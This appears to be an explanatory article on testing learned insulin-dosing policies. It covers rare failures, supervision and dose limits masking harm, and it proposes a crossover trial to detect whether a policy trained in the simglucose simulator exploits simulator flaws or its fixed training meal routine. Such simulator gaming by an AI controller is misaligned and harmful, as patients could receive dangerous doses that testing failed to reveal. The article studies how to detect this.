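Researchers in Oregon used machine learning only to detect meals and estimate their size, and left dosing to a model-predictive controller. Before their trial, described in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, they tested the detector on records of more than 115,000 meals from 150 people. Records work well for testing a detector because detecting a meal, unlike changing a dose, doesn't affect the glucose readings that follow.

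### What a short trial can miss

If all 16 participants finish the first Virginia trial, they will spend a total of 112 days at home using the learned version. Fox and colleagues' adapted policies drove glucose below 5 mg/dL about once every 4,500 simulated days. At that rate, the chance of such a failure in 112 days is about 2.5%. Even if nobody had a severe low in those 112 days, the true rate could be nearly ten per person per year (at 95% confidence, assuming independent events).

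The situations that might trigger a bad dose are also rare. If each participant's infusion set gets blocked once a year on average, there is a 74% chance that nobody will have a blockage during the home week. The trial also excludes anyone who has recently taken steroid tablets or injections, which can keep glucose high for days, so some difficult situations will be even rarer. Far more of these events should occur in the ABBA trial. If all 500 people complete the full 22 weeks, it will cover about 77,000 person-days, although the learned adviser may be in use on only some of those days.

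Group averages can hide harm to individuals. If one of 16 people spends half an hour below 70 mg/dL during an 18-hour session, the group's average time below range rises by only 0.17 percentage points. Supervision can also hide harm, because staff who see glucose falling will give sugar, making the recorded low shorter and milder than the one the policy would have caused. Counting these treatments and the grams of sugar given would recover some of the lost information.

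Dose limits cause a similar problem. Suppose a policy recommends three units for Adult 1 before lunch at 130 mg/dL, a safety rule allows only 1.5, and Adult 1 then skips lunch. By the correction-factor rule, glucose would fall to about 76 mg/dL, which is within range, whereas the full three units would have lowered it to about 23. If a trial records only delivered insulin, the safe dose will be wrongly attributed to the policy. In ABBA, the supervisory rule contributes to the recommended ratio, so its effect also needs to be separated from that of the learned policy.

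### A trial designed to detect simulator gaming

No published or registered trial seems to test directly whether these controllers exploit simulator flaws. Such a trial could start with a policy trained only in simglucose and a conventional controller tuned in the same simulator. The researchers would freeze both and publish predictions for each before anyone used either controller. The predictions should account for the trial's planned safety limits, because those limits change the doses that people receive.

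Each participant would use both controllers, in random order, on the same kinds of supervised days. One day would have regular meals, one a skipped lunch, and one an hour of afternoon exercise. A high-fat meal could test whether the policy waits too long when glucose stays high. The McGill trial suggests that it is practical to study such meals and exercise in people. Exercise is especially important to test because it remains the greatest challenge for fully automated systems, as Rayhan Lal of Stanford University argued at the conference covered by Close Concerns.

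Scheduling the difficult events also keeps the trial small. Suppose the lowest glucose on skipped-lunch days averages 15 mg/dL lower under the learned policy than under the conventional controller, and this difference has a standard deviation of 25 mg/dL between people. A trial with about two dozen participants would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Waiting for people to skip lunch on their own would take much longer.

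The pump should log every dose the policy requests alongside the dose actually delivered. Before the policy controls anyone's insulin, it could also run in the background while the conventional controller sets the doses. This would reveal alarming requests at no risk to the participant, but it couldn't show how glucose would respond to them.

Two simulations would help find the cause of a failure, one using the meal routine from training and the other using the meals participants actually ate. The table applies only if the learned policy beats the conventional controller in the simulation with the training meals.

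| With the trial's actual meals, the simulator predicts that the learned policy does | In people, it does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | No sign of simulator gaming on these days |
| Worse | Worse | The policy relied on the training routine, such as a lunch that always came |
| Better | Worse | The policy relied on an error in the simulated body or sensor |
| Worse | Better | The simulator exaggerated the harm from the changed routine |

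The researchers can't use Simglucose to make the second prediction for exercise days because it has no exercise input. For those days, they could either compare the result in people with the original prediction alone, or add an exercise model to Simglucose and test that model too.

A second learned policy would make the explanation more certain. It would have the same network, reward and amount of training as the first, but its virtual patients would sometimes skip lunch. If only the first policy did worse than the conventional controller on skipped-lunch days, that would suggest the cause was the meal routine it was trained on.
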